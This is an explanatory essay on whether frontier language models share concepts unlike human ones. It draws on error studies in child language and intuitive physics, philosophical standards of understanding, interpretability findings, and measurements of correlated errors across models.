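# Whether frontier AI models share an internal understanding that differs from human understanding

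## What the claim says and how it can be checked

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Rival companies build these models separately, yet the models often give the same wrong answer to the same question. Some researchers infer that the models share concepts that people do not have. The inference matters because people instruct and check the models in human words. If a model applies a word such as "consent" differently than people do, its good behaviour in familiar cases is a weak guide to its behaviour in unfamiliar ones.

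### Four claims in one

The idea that AI models share an understanding unlike that of people bundles four claims:

1. The models have something in common.
2. What they have in common is internal, and not only a likeness of outputs.
3. It amounts to understanding.
4. It differs from what people have.

Similar outputs, similar internals and shared understanding each need their own evidence. Matching outputs do not show that two systems work alike internally. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like*, a 2023 post on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of a person and a computer that both work out what a Python program will print. The person does this without translating the program into machine code and running the instructions one by one. Internal similarity can also fall well short of shared understanding. Two models might both have a pattern of activity that registers capital letters,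 but hardly anyone would call that a shared understanding, though theories of understanding differ on how much more is required.

An invented case shows how the first three claims can hold while the last one fails. Suppose three companies' models all call a cousin's daughter a "second cousin", where a genealogist would say "first cousin once removed". Researchers find in each model a pattern of activity that varies with how closely two people are related, and when they alter the pattern, the answers change to match. The models also use the category competently, drawing family trees and identifying when a described family is impossible. So the models have something in common, it is internal, and by most standards it is understanding. But when several thousand people are surveyed, most of them also say "second cousin". The models have the same concept as ordinary speakers, including the mistake,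 so their understanding doesn't differ from most people's.

The case is less contrived than it may look, because models learn mostly from text that people wrote.

### How a language model learns, and what an internal state is

Training begins with a very large body of text, which software cuts into tokens, pieces the size of a short word or part of a longer one. The model is a long chain of arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. Given the opening of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually comes next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was one half, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The program works out which small change to each weight would lower the penalty,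 makes those changes, and repeats the process over trillions of tokens. No one programs in definitions of concepts such as "cousin". Any concepts the model has are there because they helped with prediction or with the training that follows.

That later training turns a predictor of text into an assistant. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare the model's answers, and the training program adjusts the weights to make the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Developers also use software to check some answers, such as solutions to mathematical problems, and reward the correct ones.

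Models from different companies could make the same errors without having arrived at a new concept. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the human-like biases of language models to three sources. The training text contains the mistakes of the people who wrote it. The usual architecture lets each token draw only on the tokens before it, which makes a model sensitive to the order of information. The people who judge the answers also have biases, which training amplifies. Companies rely on broadly similar text, architectures and judges, so any of these sources could lead their models to the same errors.

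When a trained model processes a question, its weights stay fixed and only its activity changes. The model works in layers, often dozens of them. At each layer, every token has a list of numbers, commonly thousands long, which the next layer uses and updates. These lists are the model's internal states, and a single number in them rarely means much alone. *Why do children say “breaked”?* (Marcus, 1996) describes a much smaller kind of network, built to learn the English past tense, that makes this idea easier to see. In simplified form, the network represents "sing" as a set of active units that stand for its first consonant, its vowel and its final consonant. Words that sound alike share units, so what the network learns from "sing" and "sang" carries over to similar words. This is one explanation for why adults sometimes give the invented verb "spling" the past tense "splang".

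A pattern of internal activity counts as a representation if it tracks something and the model uses it in producing the output. If an outsider can tell from a model's activity what language a text is in, but nothing later in the computation uses that pattern, the pattern is not a representation. A concept is broader, and includes whatever lets a person or a model sort cases, draw inferences and act on a category such as "cousin" or "justice". It may rest on one representation or many. People routinely credit each other with concepts based on behaviour alone.

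Frontier models are the most capable general models at a given time. In November 2026 they include Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks Claude Fable 5.2 first of 74 models on its intelligence index in *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. PYMNTS reported in *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* that Claude Fable 5.2 had passed Gemini 4 Carbon on that index. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents GPT-6.2 Astra as the company's new frontier model.

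Counting agreements between AI products can mislead, because products with different names may share a model. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), those two products are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so an error they share should count only once. Companies also keep the weights of frontier models private, and outsiders mostly see only the answers. Research on internal states relies largely on open-weight models, which anyone can inspect and alter but which are usually smaller. Evidence about what frontier models do and evidence about what happens inside a model therefore tend to come from different systems.

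### Why errors count as evidence of concepts

A correct answer shows little about how someone reached it, because every sound method gives the same answer. Mistakes vary more, so psychologists have long used them to work out what a person is thinking.

The best-known example is the child who says "goed". A child who says "went" may be repeating what someone else said. But parents almost never say "goed" or "breaked", as Marcus points out, so the child cannot have learned these forms by imitation. Children also add "-ed" to nonsense words they have never heard. This suggests that the child has an unspoken rule for making the past tense and applies it even to irregular verbs.

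Marcus and his co-workers tested this in *Overregularization in language acquisition* (1992), using 11,521 irregular past-tense utterances from the everyday speech of 83 children. The children made the error in only about 4 percent of the cases where they could have made it. Marcus argues that children know the rule and most of the exceptions, and apply the rule when they fail to remember an exception. If so, they should make more errors on verbs that their parents rarely use, and the correlation was in that direction for 18 of 19 children (−0.34 on average). They should also start making the errors only after they have learned the regular ending. One boy, Adam, put the ending on regular verbs 73 percent of the time during the period in which he made the errors, and 8 percent of the time before it.

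Association was a serious rival explanation to rules, however. In 1986 David Rumelhart and James McClelland built a neural network that contained no explicit rules, only associations between sounds, and it produced the same kind of error. In such a network "grow" can become "growed" because "glow" becomes "glowed". Counting more errors of this kind could not decide between the two explanations, so Marcus looked for places where they predict different errors. If association were the cause, children should say "feeled" more readily because of "healed" and "peeled", but he found no correlation between a verb's likeness to regular verbs and its error rate. Association should also need plenty of regular examples, yet German children overextend the plural "-s", which covers fewer than 10 percent of German nouns.

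These results were evidence against the small networks of the time, but they do not rule out a network that learns as children do. They also show that a system can make the right errors without having the rule, which makes it harder to infer a language model's concepts from its mistakes.

The other classic case is an experiment on adults by Michael McCloskey, Alfonso Caramazza and Bert Green of Johns Hopkins University, which the Christian Science Monitor reported in *Naive physics* in December 1980. They showed 47 students diagrams of balls moving along curved paths and asked where each ball would go once nothing forced it to curve. The right answer is always a straight line, but 33 percent drew the ball still curving after it left a C-shaped tube, as did 51 percent for a spiral tube and 30 percent for a ball whirled on a string. Some students explained in interviews that the tube or string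 gives the ball a curving "momentum" that later runs out. Medieval scholars held a similar view and called the supposed internal push impetus. In *Naive Theories of Motion*, McCloskey (1983) concluded that people acquire well-developed theories of motion through experience, and that these theories resemble physics before Newton.

It is less clear how general the folk theory is. In *Intuitive reasoning about abstract and familiar physics problems*, Kaiser, Jonides and Alexander (1986) showed 80 students a real spiral tube and asked them to draw the paths that a ball and a stream of water would take on leaving it. The physics is the same, but 53 students drew the correct, straight path for the water and only 31 did so for the ball. Solving the water problem first did not reliably help students with the ball problem. In a second experiment, one student explained that bullets and hose water always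 go straight, while the ball would follow the curve of the tube. The researchers proposed that people first look for a familiar experience that fits, and use a theory of motion only when they find none. If this is right, people do hold the impetus idea but apply it to fewer problems than the first drawings suggested, and finding that limit took a new problem on which the theory predicted an error that many people did not make.

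The inferences were sound to the extent that they met three conditions. First, the errors were systematic. Children added the regular ending, and students bent the path the way the tube had bent. Second, the supposed rule or theory predicted errors that nobody had yet looked for, though the impetus theory met this condition only in part. Third, simpler causes did not explain the errors. Imitation does not explain "goed", and ignorance alone explains both kinds of error poorly, because they can appear after a period of doing better. Children often say "came" before they say "comed". Kaiser, McCloskey and Proffitt (1986), in *Development of intuitive theories of motion*, found that preschoolers and kindergartners did as well on the curved tube as college students, while school-aged children did worse.

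For language models, the last condition is the hardest to meet. They are trained to continue human text, so imitation is the first explanation to suspect, and nobody can dismiss it as quickly as Marcus could for children. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* adds two more ordinary causes of similar errors. Two systems may be about equally good at a task, or the task may have no clear right answer. The post compares models with people, but its reasoning applies equally to comparisons between models. In the comments, a reader proposed training a person and a model on the same unfamiliar sequence and comparing their mistakes. The post's author doubted that any comparison of output errors would be convincing without examining the mechanisms behind them. That requirement seems too strict for deciding whether anyone has a concept, since psychologists made progress with children by studying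 behaviour alone. It is much more reasonable for testing the claim that different models are similar internally.

### How talk of "alien" concepts arose

The worry about non-human concepts was at first mostly about future systems. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?*, an essay from a 2022 research fellowship at the University of Chicago, discusses whether an artificial general intelligence would think in categories that people cannot follow. It gives three reasons to expect that it would. First, the world can be divided into categories in many ways, and human needs and brains may have determined which way people use. Second, other categories may work better for a given task. Third, the true structure of the world may be unlike anything in present human thought, in which case a better model of it would move away from human concepts.

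According to the essay, alien concepts are very likely in mathematics and fundamental physics, where people also keep replacing their own concepts, but less likely for things that people perceive, such as dogs and tables. For those, a more advanced system probably would not find better features to go by than the ones people already use. The essay also presents an opposing idea as a serious possibility. This is the natural abstractions hypothesis, that the world itself leads almost any learner towards the same categories. A related possibility is that learning a human language also means learning its concepts.

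By 2023 writers were calling existing models "alien", and the word's meaning had shifted. *LLM cognition is probably not human-like* imagines a language model trained on the internet of an alien civilisation, and asks whether that model would resemble the aliens or the language models on Earth. Here "alien" describes how a model computes its predictions. Some readers objected. One listed many papers that compare language models with recordings of brain activity, and took them to show that the models' semantics is quite close to people's. The author replied that the papers concern the brain's language-processing parts, not human thinking as a whole.

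"Alien" can describe a model's mechanisms or its concepts, and the two uses are easy to confuse. A pocket calculator adds by a method no person uses, but we don't conclude that it has a strange concept of addition. An unfamiliar mechanism is therefore compatible with a familiar concept. Evidence for the stronger claim, that models have alien concepts, would be a distinction that a model relies on but no human concept captures, now called a xeno-representation.

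### The order of the checks

The first step is to choose a standard for understanding, because a model can meet one standard and fail another. The second is to count the errors that models share and ask whether the models' accuracy, their common training text or badly written questions already explain them. The third is to check whether a single model uses a concept consistently across tasks, since models that agree with one another may still apply it erratically. The last is to compare the models with people on the same questions, and the invented case of the cousins would fall under this step.

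The remaining checks involve examining the models' internal states. Researchers can measure whether different models arrange the same inputs similarly in these states, then alter the states to see whether the similarity is related to the errors. They can also search a model for distinctions that people have no word for. Whether a concept could be entirely beyond human understanding is partly a philosophical question, and it is better to address it once there are some candidate concepts to discuss.

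## Choosing a standard for understanding

Most language models can say that the moon causes the tides. Whether a model understands this depends on what understanding requires, and philosophers disagree about that. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) traces the dispute over language models to deeper disagreements about the nature of language and cognition, so more testing alone won't resolve it.

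The tides make a good example because the popular explanation, that the moon pulls the water towards it, accounts for only one of the two high tides most coasts have each day. In the standard simplified account, the moon pulls the near side of the Earth harder than the centre, and the centre harder than the far side. This difference stretches the ocean into two bulges, one facing the moon and one on the opposite side, and the turning Earth carries each coast through both. High tides come about 12 hours and 25 minutes apart, rather than exactly 12 hours, because the moon moves along its orbit while the Earth turns. The sun has the same kind of effect, a little under half as strong.

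Understanding is a separate matter from consciousness, which is about whether a system experiences anything. In their book *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) argue that ChatGPT understands questions and has beliefs. They leave out consciousness because they consider it too hard to treat in passing, and they point out that research on animal minds makes progress without deciding which animals are conscious. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) goes further and holds that a system can understand language without being conscious. Anyone who thinks that meaning requires intention, and that intention requires consciousness, will not accept that understanding and consciousness are separate.

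### Reference and grounding

One standard is whether the system's words connect to the world. A word refers when it picks something out, as "the moon" picks out the moon. Grounding is the tie between a word's meaning and perception, action, feeling or social life. By this standard, a system that has only processed the word "tide" does not understand it, however well it uses the word.

The philosopher John Searle gave the best-known argument for this in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the symbols by their shapes, copies out the symbols that the rules prescribe and passes them back. To the people outside, the answers look like those of a native speaker, yet the man doesn't understand a word. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding, because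 a program only works on the shapes of symbols. Critics replied that the man is one part of the system, and that the whole system might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rule book, do everything in his head and still not know what the symbols meant.

Cappelen and Dever think such stories show less than they seem to. The Chinese Room shows at most that fluent answers can occur without understanding, which makes them fallible evidence of understanding, as all evidence is. Jones might be innocent even if he is found standing over a corpse with a knife, but this bare possibility is no reason to doubt his guilt. To make the story count against language models, a sceptic has to name the feature the room lacks, show that understanding requires it, and show that the models lack it too.

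In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller named such a feature, the connection between words and the things they refer to. They imagined a clever octopus that listens in on the messages between two people on land and learns to use their words correctly. If the octopus had to find a coconut, its skill with the word "coconut" would be useless, because it has only connected that word with other words. It might feel the tide every day and still not know that this is what the two people call "the tide". The octopus argument is narrower than Searle's because it applies to systems that learn from text alone. At least part of it does not apply to a model that also learns from images. Searle's argument applies to any program, and he held that a camera would only supply more symbols.

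Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply that Bender and Koller assume, without showing it, that reference is the key to meaning. "Justice" is meaningful although nobody can point to its referent, and people can think about an "aphid-sized accordion" although there isn't one. Even for ordinary objects, they argue, reference determines little of a word's meaning. Postage stamps made of clear glass, or sold and tracked entirely online, would still be postage stamps, because people pay for them to have a letter delivered. On this view, a word's meaning comes mainly from its conceptual role, or how its concept relates to others, such as payment and delivery. "Tide" would get its meaning from its relations to the moon, gravity, the shore and the time of day.

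A model could pick up many of these relations from text, since people who had the concepts wrote it. Piantadosi and Hill compare this to working out a theory of gravity from the movements of the moon, which is possible because gravity produces those movements. They accept that reference is part of the role of some concepts, so the octopus does lack something. People who did not yet know that water is H2O also lacked something, but the word "water" still meant something to them. On this view, understanding comes in degrees. However, *Meaning and understanding in large language models* argues that theories of this type need some interaction with the world. Without it, a network of relations might fit another subject with the same structure just as well.

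Another reply keeps reference as the standard but denies that reference requires experience. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) describes a student, Luke, whose only information about the mathematician Peano is a false sentence crediting him with a proof that was Gödel's. When Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano. His word refers to Peano even though what he believes fits only Gödel. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would not be saying anything about anyone. Luke is, because he belongs to a community whose use of the name goes back, speaker by speaker, to Peano. Similarly, most people who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to beeches when they say "beech". Text has such a history too, and this may be enough for a model's words to refer, even if the model has no access to that history.

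Mandelkern and Linzen do not claim to have proved that models' words refer. They think it depends on whether a model belongs to the speech community, which might require intention. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) presses this point with a passage that requires anyone who picks up a name to intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Mandelkern and Linzen had anticipated this objection. They answer that the intention can only be light and implicit, since small children refer to things without having any thoughts about reference, and they leave open whether a model can have it. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) takes the middle position that a chatbot's sentences have the public meaning of their words, even though the chatbot does not intend to communicate. For comparison, a doctor who accidentally says something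 they did not mean has still said it.

The two replies require different evidence. Piantadosi and Hill require a model's internal states to relate to each other roughly as the human concepts do, and they cite a text-only model that recovered much of how colours relate to one another. Mandelkern and Linzen's standard depends on where a model's words came from and how it takes part in conversation, so its internal states matter less.

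Reference on its own is a weak standard for understanding. Galileo thought the Earth's motion caused the tides, and he dismissed the idea that the moon did. His word for the tides still referred to them, or he could not have been wrong about them. A model's word "tide" might also refer to the tides even if the model was confused about everything else to do with them.

### Ability

Someone who has only heard on television that the moon causes the tides knows that it does, but may not understand why. The philosophers Stephen Grimm and Alison Hills think the difference lies largely in what a person can do. Hills holds that someone who understands why something happens can explain it in their own words and draw the right conclusion when the facts are somewhat different. Grimm stresses the ability to see how the parts of a subject depend on each other. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding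 in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) cites both for the view that understanding means grasping connections, which allow someone to deal with new circumstances.

This standard matches how teachers test students, and it applies to any system that can answer questions. Keystones are based on the same idea. A keystone is a small set of questions that, among people, only someone who understands the concept answers correctly.

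The main worry is that a model might give the right answers without having the ability they seem to show. The computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues this in *What we risk when we confuse AI and human intelligence* (Scientific American, 2026). He and his colleagues asked 50 people and six language models to rate the credibility of news sources and justify their ratings. The models often reached conclusions similar to the people's, but their justifications drew on patterns in language, while people referred to outside facts, earlier events and experience. In other experiments, on moral dilemmas, the models wrote fluently about causes and what would have happened otherwise. Quattrociocchi regards this as pattern completion, without an understanding of how events cause outcomes.

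The experiments show only that models and people justify similar judgements differently. A model's justification is itself output, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, treats such self-reports as weak evidence of what goes on inside the model. The wording of a justification does not reveal which process produced the judgement. The fact that a model completes patterns also does not show that it does nothing else. Cappelen and Dever call this inference the "just an X" fallacy, and their counterexample is that Michael Jordan is a basketball player but not just a basketball player.

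The worry does show that familiar questions make poor tests. Many websites explain why there are two high tides a day, and a model could repeat one of those explanations. Fewer discuss a planet that turns once every 40 hours beneath a moon that hardly moves. On that planet, high tides come 20 hours apart. If the moon instead circles the planet once every 40 hours, in the same direction as the planet turns, it stays above the same spot. The water then stays high in two places, and the moon no longer makes it rise and fall. A model would meet the ability standard if it got such cases right, could explain why, and changed its answers correctly as the details changed.

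How many new cases are enough is partly a matter of judgement, as it is for people. This test requires less than grounding does in one respect, because a student who has never seen the ocean can pass it, though Galileo would have failed.

### Interpretation

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a standard that people already apply to each other. To predict what a colleague will do, people work out what the colleague probably believes and wants, and expect the colleague to act sensibly on it. They don't need to examine the colleague's brain. Dennett argued that if this strategy reliably predicts a wide range of a system's behaviour, the system has beliefs, and no further inner fact is required.

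For the tides, an observer would first suppose that a model believes the moon is their main cause. The observer would then predict that the model will tell a sailor to expect tomorrow's high tide a bit later than today's, and that it will warn a camper on the beach about the larger tides at full moon, when the sun and moon line up. The model meets the standard if such predictions keep coming true, and if the observer would predict less accurately by supposing only that the model repeats common sentences.

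The classic objection is a hypothetical machine that Ned Block described in 1981, now known as Blockhead. It has a table containing a sensible reply to anything a person might say. An observer could predict its replies well by treating it as a believer, but it only looks them up. The usual answer is that a table for even a short conversation would need more entries than there are atoms in the universe, so any real system that converses well must do something else. Blockhead therefore doesn't describe how existing models work, but it still shows that predicting a system's behavior well in this way is not, by definition, the same as showing that it understands.

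Cappelen and Dever reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They say explicitly that they are not functionalists, who hold that having a mind consists in having states that play the right roles. They treat behaviour only as strong evidence of a mind. They start from what they take to be a plain observation, that ChatGPT understands and answers questions, and add connections that people normally rely on. Anyone who understands a question knows what its words mean, anyone who reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and anyone who knows something believes it. Answering is also an action, and actions come with intentions and goals. They conclude that ChatGPT believes, wants and plans. Someone who accepts that ChatGPT answered a question about the tides, but denies that it knows anything about them, has to explain why it keeps getting such questions right.

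The argument depends almost entirely on the first observation. Cappelen and Dever defend it by claiming that people are extremely good at telling things with minds from things without, and they would put the success rate well above 99 percent. They argue that ELIZA, an early chatbot that produced canned replies, fooled people briefly if at all. But people built up this record mostly with other people, animals and inanimate objects. Until recently, almost everything that could hold a conversation was human, so the record is weak evidence of how well people would do with a fluent machine that had no mind. Cappelen and Dever consider a version of this worry in a footnote and reply that people don't seem to go by the type of body, since they readily attribute minds to fictional creatures that look nothing like humans. But fictional creatures have minds because their authors gave them minds, so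 the practice doesn't show that readers could detect a mind. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* also accepts that people's judgements about chatbots reflect a habit of seeing human traits in them.

Philosophers who start from theories of belief are often more open to AI systems having beliefs than the public debate might suggest. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that a wide range of theories allow language agents to have beliefs and desires. Language agents are systems that use a language model to plan and act, and that store their memories as text. Theories that define belief by dispositions to act and think allow them to have beliefs, but theories that tie belief to the inner make-up of humans may not. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) treats whether AI systems have stable beliefs as a largely empirical question.

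Dennett's standard gives mistakes more weight than Cappelen and Dever's argument does. Cappelen and Dever warn against treating poor performance as proof that a model has no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, and adults remember events that never happened, yet nobody concludes that they have no beliefs. The warning is fair when applied to a single error, but if a model's mistakes are so erratic that no set of beliefs predicts them, then under Dennett's standard they are evidence against its having beliefs. Mistakes that several models share could even be evidence of a belief that people lack, for example if the best way to predict all of the models were to attribute to them the same odd belief about the tides.

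### Internal organisation

Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding means grasping connections, and ask which mechanisms inside a model could do this. Their evidence comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained model carries out. They distinguish three tiers of understanding, each with its own kind of mechanism.

The lowest tier, conceptual understanding, requires an internal feature that brings together the many appearances of one thing. A feature is a direction in the space of the model's internal states, and it is more active the further the model's state lies in that direction. In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic searched for features in the company's model Claude 3 Sonnet using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's activity into many separate features, each active on few inputs. They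 found one that was active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and that reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge instead of saying that it had no physical form, which shows that the feature affects what the model writes as well as correlating with the bridge.

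State-of-the-world understanding, the middle tier, connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes. The example for this tier is Othello-GPT, a small language model that Kenneth Li and colleagues (2023) trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Players flip each other's discs, so a list of moves does not directly show who holds a square. Yet the model's moves were almost always legal, even in games that began with an opening withheld from its training. The researchers then trained probes, small programs that predict a particular fact from a model's internal states, and recovered the state of the squares with an error rate as low as 1.7 percent. When they altered the model's internal record of a disc, the model switched to moves that were legal only on the altered board.

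Li's team first tried simple probes, which look for a single direction per fact. These did badly, so the model's representation of the board seemed complicated. Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) then tested whether a disc belonged to the player about to move, instead of whether it was black or white, and the simple probes worked almost perfectly. The model had organised the board as "mine" and "yours", which any human player understands. Researchers who look for non-human concepts therefore have to consider that a representation can seem strange just because they have described it from the wrong point of view.

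The top tier, principled understanding, requires the model to find a compact rule that covers many separate facts. Nanda and colleagues trained another small model on sums in which the numbers wrap around at 113, as hours do at 12, so that 55 + 71 = 13. At first it memorised the training examples, scoring 100 percent on them but doing poorly on new sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose quickly to nearly 100 percent. The researchers had penalised large weights, which favours compact solutions over memorised cases.

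The researchers found that the model treats numbers as positions on a circle. The number *a* becomes the angle 2π*ka*/113, where *k* sets how many times the numbers run around the circle. The model adds two angles *x* and *y* with the school formula cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y* and its partner for the sine. It scores every possible answer *c* by cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. With *k* = 1, the neighbouring answers still score about 0.998, which is too close to 1 to tell them apart reliably from the correct answer. The model therefore uses five values of *k* at once, and only the correct answer scores high on all five. The researchers disabled parts of the network at different points in training and showed that this method had formed gradually while the memorised answers still dominated.

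A model would reach the first tier for tides if it had a feature that responded to tides in many languages and in pictures, responded to little else, and influenced what the model wrote about them. To reach the second, it would also have to connect tides to the moon and keep track of the water level in a story, for example by inferring that boats are lying on the mud six hours after high tide. The third would require a single mechanism that used the difference in the moon's pull across the Earth to derive the second bulge, the 25-minute delay and the larger tides at full moon.

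However, a compact rule is not necessarily an explanation. In the 1870s William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, had a machine built that used past measurements from a harbour to predict its tides, adding up regular up-and-down motions with wheels and pulleys. Mathematically, it resembles the circles in Nanda's model, but nobody would say that it understood the tides. If the moon were twice as far away, the machine would keep drawing the old curves until someone reset the wheels. This matters less for sums, because there is no hidden cause behind the rule. For the tides, principled understanding should require the rule to represent the cause. Only a test in which the cause changes would show whether it does, so the internal standard partly relies on the ability standard.

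Another difficulty, which Beckmann and Queloz raise themselves, is that a model usually runs many mechanisms in parallel for the same task, which they call a "motley mix". To add 36 and 59, one of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 models estimates the size of the result along one path and works out the last digit along another. Some mechanisms can also interfere with a sound one. Other researchers found a circuit that handles the logic of a syllogism correctly, but the model still rejects valid arguments more often when their premises sound absurd, because other mechanisms respond to the content. Beckmann and Queloz admit that people use shortcuts too, but argue that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain a lot. They conclude that models do have some kinds of understanding, but that good behaviour alone cannot show whether understanding produced it.

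Beckmann and Queloz also separate crystallised understanding, which a model acquired in training, from fluid understanding, which lets it find a new principle on the spot. The usual test of fluid understanding is ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that require the solver to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new case. Beckmann and Queloz report that language models typically find this harder than people do. The gap has mostly closed on the first version of the test. In *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026), the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported that the model scored 97.5 percent. The score doesn't show which kind of mechanism solved the puzzles.

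Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, ask how anyone can know what an internal state is about. They draw on a problem from the philosopher Jerry Fodor. A state that becomes active for dogs, and in bad light also for horses, might represent dogs and occasionally be mistaken, or it might represent dogs-or-horses-in-bad-light and never be mistaken. Correlation alone cannot show which it represents. A "tide" feature might likewise represent tides, or text that mentions both the moon and the sea. Beckmann and Queloz answer that training gives internal states their functions by selecting them for what they contribute to good predictions. Once a state has the function of representing tides, its use for anything else is an error. Landau and Keren are open to answers of this kind, but insist that researchers also show how the rest of the model uses the state. This requirement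 matters for claims about shared concepts because two models with similar internal states might still represent different things.

Othello-GPT and the addition model each learned a single task, and Claude 3 Sonnet is much less capable than the frontier models of 2026. Results from these three models show what training to predict can produce, but not how much of a current frontier model's behaviour depends on the higher tiers.

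### Several kinds of understanding

In *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer doubt that a single standard of understanding is enough. They report that researchers in language technology split almost evenly in 2022 on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in a non-trivial sense. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) summarises their view of human understanding as causal knowledge about concepts, which are internal models of the outside world and of the self. Mitchell and Krakauer suggest that language models may have a different mode of understanding, which suits problems that require vast amounts of recorded knowledge, while human understanding does better where knowledge is limited and causes matter.

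The best argument for pluralism is that something can meet one standard of understanding and fail another. Galileo's words referred to the tides, and he was easy to interpret because he had a definite, though mistaken, theory. But he could not have said correctly what would happen if the moon were further away. Kelvin's machine predicted the tides better than Galileo could, but it had no beliefs. The same can happen with a language model. *Understanding Large Language Models* describes a 2026 framework under which a machine can understand according to one account but fail according to another because it lacks a satisfactory internal model of the world. For the tides, a pluralist would report the result for each standard separately rather than combine them into a yes or no.

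Pluralism can make understanding too easy to attribute, though. If every way of handling a subject counts as a kind of understanding, a model that gets the tides wrong has its own "machine understanding" of them instead of a misunderstanding. To avoid this, each kind needs conditions under which a system would not count as having it. Hills's standard has such conditions, since there are right and wrong answers about the planet with the stationary moon. The tiers do too, as long as there is an independent way to say what a feature is for.

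Some standards are more useful than others for assessing the claim that models share a non-human understanding. Reference through a speech community is the least useful, because a word's reference is meant to stay the same even when speakers' beliefs differ. A model could use "tide" to refer to the tides and still have a concept of them unlike anyone else's. Conceptual role is more useful, since a word's roles in two systems can match in some respects and differ in others. The ability standard turns such differences into predictions about new cases, which outsiders can test on frontier models. The internal standard is still needed to assess whether the models share this understanding internally.

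Suppose three models all say that a moon fixed above one spot would still give every coast two high tides a day. They are probably misapplying a fact about the Earth, which all three could have learned from the same websites. It would be more interesting if their answers about slow planets, double moons and distant suns were also wrong, but followed from a single rule that no person uses and none of the websites contains. Suppose researchers then found a mechanism for that rule in each model, and altering it changed the answers. If the rule also let the models explain and predict some things correctly, they would share a non-human understanding of the tides in the ability sense, but if it didn't, they would share a misunderstanding.

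## Measuring shared errors and ruling out other causes

Three models could make the same mistake about the tides by coincidence. To find out whether models share errors more generally, researchers ask many models the same questions, often thousands of them, and count how often the models' mistakes match. Most use multiple-choice questions, which make it easy to tell whether two mistakes are the same. The evidence comes only from the models' behaviour, so it can cover frontier models too.

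### Two measures of agreement

The simpler measure is how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both got wrong. It leaves out correct answers because two good models agree on most questions by being right. A question with four options has three wrong ones, so two models that picked among those at random would match a third of the time.

Chance-corrected agreement uses all the questions. It compares how often two models give the same answer with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would do so:

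(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

A score of 0 means the models agree as often as unrelated models would, and 1 means they always agree. A negative score means they agree less often than unrelated models would.

Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions with four options each, and each model gets 800 right. Both miss the same 100 questions, and each misses another 100 that the other gets right, which leaves 700 that both get right. They choose the same wrong option on 60 of the 100 questions they both miss. The first measure is 60 percent, compared with 33 percent if they chose among the three wrong options at random.

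For the second measure, the models agree on 700 + 60 = 760 questions, so observed agreement is 0.76. Unrelated models with this accuracy would both be right on 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 of the questions. They would both be wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and would give the same wrong answer on a third of those. Expected agreement is therefore 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 0.653. The corrected score is (0.76 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.31.

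Most of that score comes from the models failing on the same questions rather than choosing the same wrong option. Unrelated models would fail together on only 40 questions. The score would still be 0.23 if the two models had failed together on 100 questions and matched on just a third of them, but it would be only 0.03 if they had failed together on 40 and matched on 60 percent of those. A shared misconception should lead models to the same wrong option, so the first measure is more relevant here, although it uses far fewer questions.

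### What researchers have found

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study to use the first measure and covers over 350 models. On Stanford University's HELM leaderboard, 71 models had answered 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60 percent of the time on average. On a leaderboard run by the company Hugging Face, 349 models had answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options. When two of these models were both wrong, they chose the same option 42 percent of the time on average, compared with about 13 percent if they had chosen randomly.

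Models agreed more often on their errors if they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also agreed more often on their errors, even after the researchers adjusted for these factors. On HELM, their regression gives an agreement rate of about 60 percent for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74 percent if both are one standard deviation above average.

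Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. They defined a model's error as the gap between its rating and a person's. These errors were strongly correlated too, at about 0.65 for typical models from different companies. This result is harder to interpret because both models' errors are measured against the same human rating, so one careless human rating makes both models look wrong in the same direction. If the human ratings were as noisy as the models' ratings, sharing them would by itself produce a correlation of 0.5.

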